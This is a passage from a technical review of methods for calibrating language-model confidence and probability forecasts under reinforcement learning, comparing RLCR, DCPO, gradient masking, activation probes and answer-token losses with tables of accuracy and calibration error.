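| None | 0.344 | 0.469 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
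| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Starting from CalibSFT also improved calibration and ranking for four other reinforcement learning methods, with no loss of average accuracy. This supports the view that a narrow range of starting confidences limits training. But CalibSFT also moves the starting confidences closer to the right values, so the wider range may not explain all of the improvement.

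Event forecasts would need different targets. If 90% of the samples answer "yes", s is 0.9 if the event happens and 0.1 if it doesn't, and neither figure estimates the event's probability. A developer could still widen the range first, but take the targets from empirical rates or market prices.

### Copying from the reasoning

When the final number is too extreme, the model may have weighed the argument badly at the last step, or it may have copied an overconfident conclusion from its reasoning. To test for copying, Yaldiz and colleagues took a question that the model had answered with near certainty, replaced its reasoning with a passage supporting a different label, and had the model answer again. The same model had written the replacement passage for another question in the dataset.

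| Model | Commonsense answers that flipped | Content-moderation answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.9% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.4% | 96.9% |

The flipped answers still had token probabilities close to 1. A model that weighed the new reasoning against the question should have become less certain, since the passage was about something else. The decision token's probability therefore mostly reflects how clearly the reasoning states a conclusion. Yaldiz and colleagues infer that a repair has to act directly on the decision token, so they give that token a separate loss.

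But the swap creates a conflict that rarely arises in normal use, so it cannot show how often the reasoning changes the model's answer. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this on Eternis-Forecaster 32B, which the company Eternis trained to answer open-ended questions about future events. They inserted an empty reasoning block to force the model to answer immediately, then compared these answers with its normal responses.

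The model's average confidence on each question was nearly the same with and without reasoning. The rank correlation between the two was 0.90 on the main test set and 0.87 and 0.78 on two sets of unfamiliar questions. On the main set, the model's answer without reasoning matched its most common answer after reasoning for 67% of questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points, so most of any gap between this model's confidence and its accuracy must exist before it starts reasoning.

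The two results are compatible because the question and the news articles largely determine what the reasoning will conclude, and the answer tokens then repeat that conclusion. Even so, Sarfati and colleagues found signs that the copying is incomplete. When they removed one article at a time from the prompts of the 8-billion-parameter version, the stated probability moved by more than 0.05 in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those 460, the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between samples. However, they measured this change by comparing words and characters, which could miss a small but decisive edit.

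For a probability forecast, the natural way to do the swap is between two responses to the same question. The developer takes one response that ended in 0.7 and another that ended in 0.9, deletes every stated probability from the reasoning, and has the model write the final number again after each. If the model writes 0.7 and 0.9 again, the reasoning determines the forecast. If it writes 0.9 both times, it is mostly responding to the question itself. A model that writes "0.7" with a probability of 0.99 is still forecasting 70%, so a near-certain token is not a fault here.

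### Drift under a correctness reward

The next test follows these quantities through training. In the run by Ma and colleagues described earlier, the variance of Qwen3-8B's confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001 as its average rose from 0.88 to above 0.98. They present the accompanying rise in PCE, the measure that counts only overconfident bins, as a result on one 2024 competition, but the figures match the averages over five problem sets in their main results:

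| Where the confidence comes from | ECE before | ECE after | PCE before | PCE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| Number written by the model | 0.435 | 0.372 | 0.426 | 0.363 |

PCE rose for the token probabilities but fell for the written confidence, so the direction of the drift depends on which measure of confidence the developer uses. Ma and colleagues define PCE as the sum of some of the terms in ECE, so it cannot be larger than ECE when both use the same bins. The PCE of 0.362 in the first row is larger, so it must have been calculated differently, perhaps as an average over the overconfident bins alone. The rise in average confidence is therefore better evidence of drift than the rise in PCE.

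It is also unclear which tokens drifted. Ma and colleagues define this confidence as the product of the probabilities of all tokens in the response. For a solution hundreds of tokens long, that product would normally be tiny, so an average of 0.88 suggests they adjusted for length or used only part of the response. If the figure covers the whole response, the model's wording may simply have become more predictable.

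Some models are already so confident before training that their confidence can hardly rise further. In the experiments by Yaldiz and colleagues, GRPO raised the smallest model's accuracy on commonsense questions from 67.5% to 73.7% and lowered its ECE from 0.299 to 0.244. The answer-token probabilities were close to 1 both before and after training, so nearly all of the improvement in ECE came from the additional correct answers. A developer who measured calibration only after training might have blamed GRPO for overconfidence that was already there.

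Someone training a forecaster should log the written forecasts separately from the token probabilities. The token probabilities of the model in the running example rise equally whether it learns to write 0.7 every time or 0.9 every time, but always writing 0.7 makes its calibration perfect, while always writing 0.9 doubles its calibration gap from 0.10 to 0.20.

### Accuracy against calibration

Ma and colleagues argue that the drift is unavoidable when the same tokens serve two goals. Let R be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the confidence of a response. Write P for the model's accuracy on a question and C for its average confidence. They assume that the model is overconfident, so C is greater than P, and that right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. They then compare the gradient that raises accuracy with the gradient that improves calibration,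 and find that the inner product of the two is

−(rate at which the calibration loss rises with C) × Cov(R, φ)

Both factors are positive under the assumptions, so the inner product is negative, and a step that helps one goal should hurt the other. (The inner product uses the Fisher metric, which measures a change in the weights by how much it changes the model's output probabilities.)

For example, suppose a model is right 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.95 when right and 0.85 when wrong. Its overall confidence is 0.91. If training raises accuracy to 70% by making right responses more common, overall confidence rises to 0.92, although an overconfident model needs to lower its confidence. But the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.31 to 0.22.

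The proof misses this because it holds accuracy fixed when it differentiates the calibration loss, although that loss compares confidence with the model's current accuracy. For the squared gap (C − P)², including the missing term turns the inner product into

2(C − P)[Var(R) − Cov(R, φ)]

Var(R) is P(1 − P), and Cov(R, φ) is P(1 − P) times the difference in average confidence between right and wrong responses. That difference cannot exceed 1, so the bracket is never negative. Under Ma and colleagues' own assumptions, accuracy training therefore narrows the average gap for this loss. The conflict they describe exists only in the sense that accuracy training pushes confidence up while a calibration loss with a fixed target pushes it down.

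Whether the two goals interfere in practice therefore has to be tested. Across the five problem sets, Ma and colleagues report an accuracy of 56.5% for RLCR, which rewards both goals together, and 60.4% for GRPO with a correctness reward. But GRPO's accuracy fell to 57.4% when the prompt also asked for a confidence, as RLCR's prompt does. On this fairer comparison, RLCR's accuracy is only about one point lower. A developer can test for interference directly by computing the gradient for each goal on the same batch of rollouts and taking the inner product of the two, once for the reasoning tokens and once for the answer tokens. If the inner product for the reasoning tokens is negative in batch after batch, that is a good reason not to apply the calibration reward to them.

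When the forecast itself is the output, there is no separate accuracy goal. In the running example, the calibrated forecast of 0.7 also earns the highest expected Brier reward. A better model should have better resolution and calibration, and the Brier reward encourages both. Ma and colleagues' proposition therefore does not apply, although a noisy advantage can still train the reasoning and the number differently.

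Their second theoretical claim, that without a term rewarding variety any optimal solution under a correctness reward puts all its probability on one right response, is too strong. The objective is the total probability of right responses, so a model that gives each of two right responses half the time scores as well as one that always gives the first. They acknowledge in their appendix that any mixture of right responses is optimal and that single responses are only the extreme points of this set. Even a model that collapsed onto one right response to a question would not be overconfident on that question, because it would always be right. The overconfidence would have to come from similar questions on which the model was equally certain but less often right, which they suggest but do not prove.

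Training can still narrow the range of responses along the way. By the formula πᵢ(uᵢ − J), a correct response with a probability of 0.4 is reinforced four times as strongly as an equally correct response with a probability of 0.1. The more probable response therefore increases its lead, although the reinforcement weakens as accuracy approaches 100%. With a proper score, the model in the running example could keep many lines of reasoning and still be optimal, provided they all ended in a forecast of 0.7.

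### Reading the model's activations

A forecast can be poor because the model lacks the information or because it fails to put the information into the stated number. Sarfati and colleagues tried to separate these causes with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict whether the model's answer will turn out to be right from its activations, the numbers the model computes internally. The model's own weights stay fixed. They tried probes on all 36 layers of Eternis-Forecaster 8B and chose one that reads layer 21 late in the response. They also trained probes on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

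| Model | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe | Ranking, stated confidence | Ranking, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe halved the calibration error but was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model's stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 0.5 and too high above it. Answers given with a confidence of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those given with 0.75 were right 44% of the time. A simple recalibration formula might have corrected this just as well, since the probe had the advantage of training on recorded outcomes and the stated confidence did not. The result therefore gives little reason to think that this model contains a better forecast than the one it writes. (Some of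 the researchers work for Eternis.)

The evidence is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air. Its probe ranked answers better, and the advantage was still 0.110 (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149) after Sarfati and colleagues dropped responses in which a probability appeared partway through the reasoning. No recalibration formula that preserves the order of the forecasts could produce that gain. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage after a similar check was 0.055, and the interval included zero.

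It is unclear what the probes detect. A probe could do well partly by detecting prompts that contain a clear answer. Eternis-Forecaster 8B was right 86% to 94% of the time when the news articles in the prompt mentioned the right answer, compared with 26% to 33% otherwise. Probes applied at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, also ranked answers about as well as those applied later, which would fit this explanation.

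Comparing the probe with the stated forecast, before and after recalibration, can help a developer decide what to fix. If the probe ranks events better, the model is losing information when it states its forecast, and training the answer tokens should help. If the probe only has a lower ECE than the uncorrected forecast, recalibration may be enough. If it is no better on either measure, the model probably needs better evidence or better reasoning. As with any other forecaster, the developer has to test the probe on later questions than those it was trained on. The two measures can also disagree. On mathematics problems, Sarfati and colleagues found that for a model trained with Ma and colleagues' method, the probe ranked answers better than any alternative, but the recalibrated stated confidence had a lower ECE (0.125 against 0.143).

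### Crossing two checkpoints

None of these tests directly compares how much training changed the reasoning with how much it changed the final step. The policy gradient gives both the same advantage, but they need not change equally. In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separately measured how often a model's first attempt at a multiplication problem was right and how often it rejected a wrong attempt and tried again. On the hardest problems, the model trained with reinforcement learning got fewer than 20% of first attempts right but still rejected roughly half of the wrong ones. A model that had learned from written examples of self-correction rejected almost none. If a model gets 20% of its attempts right, accepts all of those, rejects half of the others and retries until it accepts an answer, its final accuracy is 33%, close to the observed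 34%.

A developer can make a similar separation for forecasts, using one checkpoint from before training and one from after. Each checkpoint writes reasoning for the same validation questions, and the developer cuts the text off before the forecast. Each checkpoint then gives a numerical forecast from both sets of reasoning. This produces four combinations, two of which pair one checkpoint's reasoning with the other's forecast.

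As an illustration, suppose that the old checkpoint behaves as in the running example, with an average Brier loss of 0.23, and that the new one always says 0.9, with a loss of 0.25. The invented figures below show how three different causes would appear:

| Reasoning from | Forecast from | Loss if training changed only the reasoning | Loss if it changed only the final step | Loss if the error needs both changes |
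|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Old | New | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| New | Old | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| New | New | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the loss rises whenever the new checkpoint writes the reasoning, regardless of which checkpoint gives the number, the new reasoning leads to overconfident conclusions. If the loss rises whenever the new checkpoint gives the number, the change is in the final step, where the model turns its reasoning into a number. In the last column, the new checkpoint gives 0.9 only after its own reasoning, perhaps because it has learned to give a high number after certain phrases.

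In practice, the reasoning and the final step will probably both contribute. The developer can estimate the reasoning's contribution by switching from old to new reasoning, once with each checkpoint supplying the number, and averaging the two changes in loss. The same calculation for the final step gives its contribution, and the two add up to the total change. In the last column, each would be 0.01. The developer can measure how far each switch moves the forecasts without knowing the outcomes, but needs the outcomes to tell whether calibration got worse.

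The developer should cut the text before the first stated probability. If the reasoning already contains "so the chance is about 90%", both checkpoints will probably copy it, and the final step will appear not to contribute to the miscalibration. The old checkpoint may also handle the new one's reasoning badly just because it is unfamiliar, so the same test is worth running with two similar checkpoints from early in training to see how much the loss changes anyway.

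The crossing test shows where behaviour changed, but not which part of the gradient caused the change. The same weights produce the reasoning and the forecast, so an update from the reasoning tokens can alter the number the model writes after the same reasoning. To find the cause, the developer has to retrain the model with one part of the gradient switched off.

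## Restricting the gradient to chosen tokens

A developer can switch off part of the gradient with a gradient mask, a list of ones and zeros with one entry for each token in a rollout. The training program multiplies each token's term in the loss by its entry, so a token marked zero adds nothing to the update. To stop the reward from reinforcing the reasoning, the developer marks every reasoning token zero and every answer token one. The reasoning part of the policy gradient disappears and the answer part remains:

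masked gradient = E[A ∇ log π(a | x, z)]

The model still writes the reasoning z before each forecast, and the forecast still depends on z. Training takes z as given and changes only how likely each number is to follow it.

### What one lucky outcome reinforces

Suppose that, in the running example, the model writes 400 tokens of argument before each forecast. Before a forecast of 0.9, it writes that the leading team has the ball and that its opponents look tired, and leaves out everything in the opponents' favour. Before a forecast of 0.7, it weighs both sides. The number itself takes three tokens.

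If the event happens, the 0.9 rollouts have an advantage of +0.04 and the 0.7 rollouts have one of −0.04. Without a mask, the update makes all 403 tokens of a one-sided rollout more likely and all 403 tokens of a balanced one less likely. With the mask, the same outcome directly affects only three tokens in each rollout.

Unmasked training corrects this in the long run, because a miss penalizes the one-sided argument four times as much as a hit rewards it. But a particular argument may come up too rarely for this correction to happen. If it comes up for only three independent events, there is a 34% chance that all three happen, and then training never discourages it.

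### Why an unbiased gradient can damage reasoning

Singh and colleagues report that optimizing the final probability makes the reasoning incoherent. This is puzzling because, with a proper score and a sound advantage estimator, the average update points towards a better expected score and does not favour incoherent text.

Noise makes individual updates differ from the average, and most of it comes from the reasoning tokens. If every token's gradient were about the same size and unrelated to the others, 400 reasoning tokens would account for about 99% of the variance of the update. The real share is probably lower, because many words in a sentence are nearly certain given the words before them, and such tokens have small gradients.

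Giving every token in a rollout the same advantage adds to the noise. Suppose half the rollouts mention the weather, which has no bearing on the event or the forecast. In a group of eight, the weather may by chance appear in three of the four rollouts that end in 0.9, and training then reinforces mentioning the weather along with that forecast. On another question, the weather may coincide with the worse forecast, so this error also averages out eventually. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes the same weakness in systems that take many steps before forecasting, where a reward for the outcome alone shows little about which steps helped.

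Rewards like those of Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, however, do not depend on coherence. Arguments that the team will lose, followed by a forecast of 0.7, receive the same reward as a sound argument for 0.7. The gradient is an unbiased estimate of how to raise the expected reward, which is the same for both passages, so it does not favor the sound argument.

The most likely explanation combines these effects. Later updates tend to correct noise that pushes the forecast away from 0.7. But the reward doesn't penalize reasoning that becomes a little less coherent without changing the forecast, so small random changes can accumulate. If this is right, a less noisy target should slow the damage but not prevent it entirely.

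Developers who train the reasoning sometimes add such a push themselves. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, who trained on prediction-market questions, penalized gibberish, non-English text and missing rationales. These penalties catch obvious breakdowns, but not a fluent argument that fails to support its forecast. The results from Turtel and colleagues and from *Future-as-Label* also show that unmasked training on real outcomes can improve calibration, so any damage it does to the reasoning doesn't necessarily ruin the forecasts.

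### What the mask prevents the model from learning

The mask also blocks a useful correction. If each passage in the running example almost always leads to the same number, unmasked training can still improve the forecasts by making the balanced passage more common. Masked training cannot do this directly because it can only change the number that follows each passage, and it needs some rollouts in which 0.7 follows the one-sided argument to make that change.

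One remedy is to sample several numbers after each passage. In this example, eight full rollouts take 3,224 tokens, and sampling seven more numbers for each passage adds 168, or about 5%. Comparing each number with the others that followed the same passage then removes differences between passages from the advantage. If the model still writes 0.9 nearly every time, the developer can sample the numbers at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and correct the update for the changed probabilities.

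If the reasoning states a probability, the answer will usually copy it, and the tokens that determine the forecast will be masked and receive no gradient. To prevent this, the prompt should ask for the probability only at the end, or the mask should treat everything from the first stated probability onward as the answer.

Masking keeps the reward from changing the text, but it does not guarantee that the text explains the forecast. Even when the correction works, a model can learn to write a one-sided argument and then forecast 0.7. The number is right, but a reader who relies on the argument will not see where it came from.

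### Length, the KL penalty and shared weights

Standard GRPO divides each rollout's loss by its length in tokens, so a developer who removes some tokens from the loss has to decide whether to count them in that length. If only three of a rollout's 403 tokens remain in the loss, dividing by 403 makes the answer gradient about 134 times smaller than dividing by three. Common optimizers such as Adam divide each step by the recent size of the gradient, which largely cancels a constant factor like this.

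They do not cancel differences between rollouts. If the program divides each rollout's loss by its total length, a forecast after 200 tokens of reasoning gets about twice the weight of one after 400. This gives more weight to questions on which the model reasons briefly, but it does not favour one number over another after the same reasoning, because the length of the reasoning is fixed before the model writes the number. Dividing by the number of unmasked tokens, or by a constant, avoids the problem.

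Many training programs also penalize the model for departing from its original version, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two versions assign to each token. This penalty should have its own mask, because a single mask for the entire loss would remove it from the reasoning tokens and keep it on the answer tokens. The penalty is useful on the reasoning tokens, where it pulls the text towards the original and the reward does not. On the answer tokens it does harm by pulling the forecasts back towards their original values, which may be overconfident.

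The reasoning can change even when every reasoning token is masked, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the forecast. An update that makes a forecast of 0.7 more likely may therefore also change how the model reasons. To detect this, the developer can save a few hundred passages of reasoning at the start of training and track the average log probability that later checkpoints assign to them. A steady fall means the reasoning is drifting.

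The developer can prevent drift altogether by training only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and switching it on only when the model writes the forecast. The original model then produces all the reasoning, but this means the reasoning can never improve.

### The football study

Singh and colleagues applied these ideas to win probabilities in the National Football League (NFL). At each play, a 7-billion-parameter model forecasts the probability that the team with the ball will win. They trained it with the empirical-rate reward alone, without supervised fine-tuning.

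The researchers considered three ways of training the model. In ordinary reasoning training, the model reasons before forecasting, and the policy gradient applies to all tokens. In masked training, it also reasons first, but the gradient does not apply to the reasoning tokens. In direct prediction, it states the probability without reasoning. The baselines were the betting market, a larger frontier model not trained on the task, and a tabular estimator of win probability.

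Ordinary training corrupted the reasoning, but after masked training the forecast still followed from the reasoning. It was the model that predicted directly, without reasoning, that matched the betting market's calibration and was better calibrated than the frontier model. Singh and colleagues claim that the mask's advantage is that users still get an explanation that fits the forecast.

The trained model, the frontier model and the tabular estimator had the same Brier score, which combines calibration and resolution (how well forecasts separate likely wins from unlikely ones). Since the frontier model had worse calibration, its resolution should be somewhat better, at least if calibration and Brier score were measured on the same plays. So the smaller, trained model probably gained calibration without matching the frontier model's resolution.

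The recommended method replaces the outcome with an empirical rate and masks the reasoning tokens from the gradient. To separate the effects of these two changes, a developer would need four runs, using each reward with and without the mask. Apart from any effect on reasoning, the empirical rate also prevents the overconfidence that dividing by the group's standard deviation causes with chance outcomes, because the target no longer changes with the result of the game. In the running example, the divided advantages are always +1 for a forecast of 0.7 and −1 for 0.9.

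This evidence comes from one preprint on one sport, and football may be unusually well suited to a method that does not train the reasoning. If a table of past results can match the model, a few facts such as the score and the time remaining must contain most of the available information, which leaves little for reasoning to add. A forecast about a foreign election may depend much more on finding the relevant facts and working out what follows from them.

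### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues propose Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), which uses a mask to apply different rewards to different tokens. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reasoning and answer tokens get an advantage based on correctness, and the confidence tokens get one based on calibration, so neither reward directly reinforces the other's tokens.

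The target for the stated confidence is halfway between the rollout's own correctness (1 or 0) and the fraction of rollouts in its group that are right. If six of eight rollouts are right, the target is 0.875 for the right ones and 0.375 for the wrong ones. The confidence reward is the negative absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target. DCPO normalizes each reward separately, using its mean and standard deviation within the group.

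Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for about 120 steps on mathematics problems. The table gives averages over five test sets. The confidence values come from the model's written statements, except where a separate classifier supplies them.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO with a correctness reward | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| GRPO, plus a separate classifier for confidence | 60.4% | 0.271 |
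| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separating the two goals | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO's ECE is far below the untrained model's, but only 0.011 below that of RLCR, which uses Damani and colleagues' correctness-plus-Brier reward and no mask. Most of the improvement must therefore come from rewarding calibration rather than from the mask. The last row shows that separating the goals matters a great deal for DCPO's own rewards, but RLCR achieves good calibration without it.

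The mask seems to protect accuracy more than it improves calibration. DCPO leads RLCR by about four points in accuracy, though the evidence from Qwen3-8B alone is thin. Both methods scored 90.2% on the largest test set, which has 500 problems, and DCPO's nine-point lead on a 2024 competition with 30 problems amounts to fewer than three problems. But DCPO was also more accurate in other tests. Averaged over the same five sets, Qwen3-14B reached 64.5% with DCPO and 59.8% with RLCR, with an ECE of about 0.14 for both. On three sets of programming problems, accuracy was 51.5% with DCPO and 48.2% with RLCR.

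Ma and colleagues prove that confidence converges to the right value under a strictly proper scoring rule. The proof does not cover the confidence reward, which uses absolute error, because absolute error is not proper for right-or-wrong targets. Suppose a model is right in 70% of its rollouts and cannot tell which ones. With a large group, the target is 0.85 for 70% of the rollouts and 0.35 for the rest. The average absolute error is smallest at a confidence of 0.85, whereas the average squared error is smallest at the correct value of 0.7.

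Using only the group's accuracy as the target avoids this problem, since every rollout then has the same target of 0.7, but it raised the ECE from 0.128 to 0.209. Using only the rollout's own correctness gave an ECE of 0.138 and lowered accuracy by two points. Ma and colleagues conclude that the group's accuracy steadies training and that each rollout's own correctness helps the model distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

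### Why averaging over rollouts does not work for events

DCPO's group average seems like a convenient replacement for the empirical rate because it needs no past data. Averaging reduces noise in mathematics because each rollout can be right or wrong independently of the others. If the model solves a problem in 70% of its attempts, the variance is 0.21 for a single result and 0.21/8, or about 0.026, for the average of eight.

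All rollouts for a forecasting question share one outcome. If eight rollouts answer "yes", their average accuracy is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, so the variance is still 0.21. If six answer "yes" and two answer "no", the average is 0.75 or 0.25. These averages measure how far the samples agree, whatever the event's probability. Removing the noise requires averaging over different events.

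### A separate loss for the answer token

A mask can also remove the reward from the answer and leave it on the reasoning. Yaldiz and colleagues, most of them at Amazon Web Services (AWS), do this in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They found that the answer token copies the conclusion of the reasoning with near certainty, so they set the token's advantage to zero and train it with a separate loss.

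The loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability) over a target distribution. The target puts all its weight on the answer if it is right and spreads its weight evenly over all the options if it is wrong. The program multiplies this loss by 0.001 and adds it to the GRPO loss for the other tokens, which still get a correctness reward.

A loss of this kind avoids some of the noise in a policy gradient. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model samples an option and is rewarded with 1 if the option is correct or 0 if it is not, minus the probability it gave that option. The average policy gradient is exactly half the gradient that improves the Brier score. When the correct label is available, directly differentiating the Brier score leads to the same optimum without the noise from sampling an option, although any noise in the label remains.

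Yaldiz and colleagues compared their method with GRPO and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to give the correct label without reasoning first. For each kind of task, they used 500 training examples, taken from CommonsenseQA and the OpenAI moderation set. They used OpenBookQA and XSTest to test the models on unfamiliar data. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE, with the probability of the answer token as the confidence.

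| Test set | Qwen3 size | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | GRPO with answer-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 1.7B | 67.5%, 0.299 | 68.6%, 0.074 | 73.7%, 0.244 | 73.7%, 0.160 |
| CommonsenseQA | 4B | 77.0%, 0.210 | 79.1%, 0.088 | 81.8%, 0.170 | 79.2%, 0.129 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8B | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 | 82.4%, 0.106 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.7B | 78.8%, 0.190 | 79.2%, 0.046 | 86.2%, 0.115 | 88.3%, 0.053 |
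| OpenBookQA | 4B | 88.4%, 0.107 | 89.8%, 0.048 | 92.8%, 0.067 | 93.7%, 0.019 |
| OpenBookQA | 8B | 91.6%, 0.072 | 91.8%, 0.043 | 94.4%, 0.049 | 95.6%, 0.018 |
| OpenAI moderation | 1.7B | 82.2%, 0.162 | 83.7%, 0.035 | 87.8%, 0.122 | 88.6%, 0.087 |
| OpenAI moderation | 4B | 74.1%, 0.243 | 87.5%, 0.053 | 89.0%, 0.110 | 89.6%, 0.071 |
| OpenAI moderation | 8B | 81.8%, 0.173 | 88.1%, 0.039 | 88.8%, 0.107 | 88.5%, 0.071 |
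| XSTest | 1.7B | 74.9%, 0.230 | 76.0%, 0.119 | 79.8%, 0.202 | 80.0%, 0.155 |
| XSTest | 4B | 80.9%, 0.182 | 86.2%, 0.083 | 87.8%, 0.122 | 87.6%, 0.089 |
| XSTest | 8B | 83.6%, 0.155 | 86.8%, 0.068 | 86.2%, 0.135 | 88.7%, 0.064 |

The answer-token loss lowered the ECE in all twelve comparisons with GRPO, from 0.133 to 0.085 on average, while average accuracy stayed at about 86%. Supervised fine-tuning was even better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.063 and the lowest value in nine of the twelve rows, but its accuracy was about three points lower. It uses a different loss from the other methods and no reasoning, so the table cannot show which difference improved its calibration.

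Part of the remaining error comes from the target itself. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and there are K options. The loss is lowest when the probability of the answer token equals its average target:

p + (1 − p)/K

With p = 0.7 and two options, this is 0.85. The model would be overconfident even if training worked perfectly. On the moderation set, the largest model chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" and is right 88.5% of the time. The formula implies an ECE of about 0.06 for this model, and the measured value was 0.071.

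Always using the correct label as the target would remove this bias, since the best probability would then be p. Yaldiz and colleagues avoid stronger penalties on wrong answers because the answer token might then contradict the reasoning. If the reasoning supports "safe" but the loss pushes the probability of "safe" below one half, the model will contradict its reasoning by writing "unsafe". A model that writes its forecast as a number can instead lower it from 0.9 to 0.7 and still favor the same answer.

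### The case for rewarding the reasoning

A serious objection to keeping calibration rewards off the reasoning is that masked training cannot reward the model for noticing that a poll is out of date, or for considering how the other side might win. This matters if the reasoning largely determines the forecast, because the model must then weigh the evidence there. Masked training can still teach the model that a certain kind of confident reasoning usually warrants a forecast of 0.7, and the model can also use the question and the news articles directly when it produces the answer tokens.

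Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, take this view. Their method asks the model for two numbers, its confidence that the reasoning is sound and its confidence that the answer is right. Write r for the reasoning confidence, q for the answer confidence and c for correctness. The reward starts from RLCR's c − (q − c)² and subtracts a further penalty:

- λ₁(q − r)² if the answer is right, so the two confidences should agree.
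- λ₂r² if the answer is wrong, so confidence in the reasoning should have been low.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ control the size of the penalties. The table compares the method with a plain correctness reward and with RLCR, after training on mathematics. The unfamiliar tasks are three sets of complex reasoning questions and three of factual questions.

| Model | Training | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: ECE | Unfamiliar tasks: accuracy | Unfamiliar tasks: ECE |
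|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness reward | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correctness reward | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |

RL-ARC improves on RLCR in every column. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ECE is 0.04 lower both in mathematics and on unfamiliar tasks. For Qwen3-8B, it is 0.01 lower in mathematics and 0.05 lower on unfamiliar tasks. Like DCPO, RL-ARC recovers some of the accuracy that RLCR loses, but without a mask. A conflict between accuracy and calibration in the reasoning tokens therefore can't fully explain that loss.

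It is less clear that the gain comes from better assessment of the reasoning. The reward is not proper. If both weights equal λ and the answer has a probability p of being right, the best answer confidence is

q = p/(1 + λp(1 − p))

With p = 0.7 and λ = 0.5, this is 0.63. The reward therefore favours underconfidence, which helps when models start out overconfident. In Lee and Lee's ablation, the penalty for wrong answers produced the improvement in ECE. Used alone, it lowered the ECE on unfamiliar tasks to 0.15, compared with 0.20 for RLCR. But an ideal learner would respond to that penalty by always stating zero confidence, which would convey nothing about its reasoning.

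The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one hardly changed for Qwen2.5-7B, which is consistent with a uniform reduction in confidence. But for Qwen3-8B it rose from 0.76 to 0.83 in mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.69 on unfamiliar tasks, which a uniform reduction could not cause. Lee and Lee also report that confidence in the reasoning became better calibrated. They used another language model to judge whether the reasoning was correct, and acknowledge that this model made mistakes.

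RL-ARC would need to be changed for event forecasts, because it treats a wrong answer as evidence of bad reasoning. That is sensible for a mathematics problem, but in the running example a model can weigh all the evidence correctly, answer "yes" and still be wrong 30% of the time. The penalty would then lower the model's confidence in sound reasoning. Scoring the forecast against how often similar past events happened would avoid this, but only where there are enough such events.

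Lee and Lee did not compare RL-ARC with DCPO or with any other mask, so the disagreement is unresolved even for questions with correct answers. A developer can test a compromise by giving the reasoning tokens a mask value between zero and one. With a value of 0.1 and a constant divisor, each outcome has a tenth of its usual direct effect on the reasoning. Training can then average over more outcomes before the reasoning changes much, and the model can still learn which arguments lead to better forecasts.

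## Training the forecast directly

With a gradient mask, the training program still samples a number and rewards it. Two other designs change how the model produces the forecast. In direct prediction, the model forecasts without writing any reasoning that training could corrupt. In a differentiable readout, the model may reason first, but the program computes the forecast from the probabilities the model gives to a few answer tokens. Those probabilities change smoothly with the model's weights, so the program can compute the score's gradient directly. Sampled forecasts need a policy gradient because a written "0.9" stays "0.9" when the weights change slightly.

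### Direct prediction

If the model in the running example writes three tokens per response instead of 403, the same computing budget covers many more events, although the model still has to read the question and the news for each one. This helps with football, where past games supply hundreds of thousands of plays, but it helps less with politics, where training is limited more by the number of outcomes than by computing time.

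Training should also be more stable, because there are no reasoning tokens to add noise or be reinforced by a lucky outcome. If the forecast also comes from a readout, the program does not need to sample anything, and training becomes ordinary supervised training of a classifier. In the football study, direct prediction made Singh and colleagues' model as well calibrated as the betting market.

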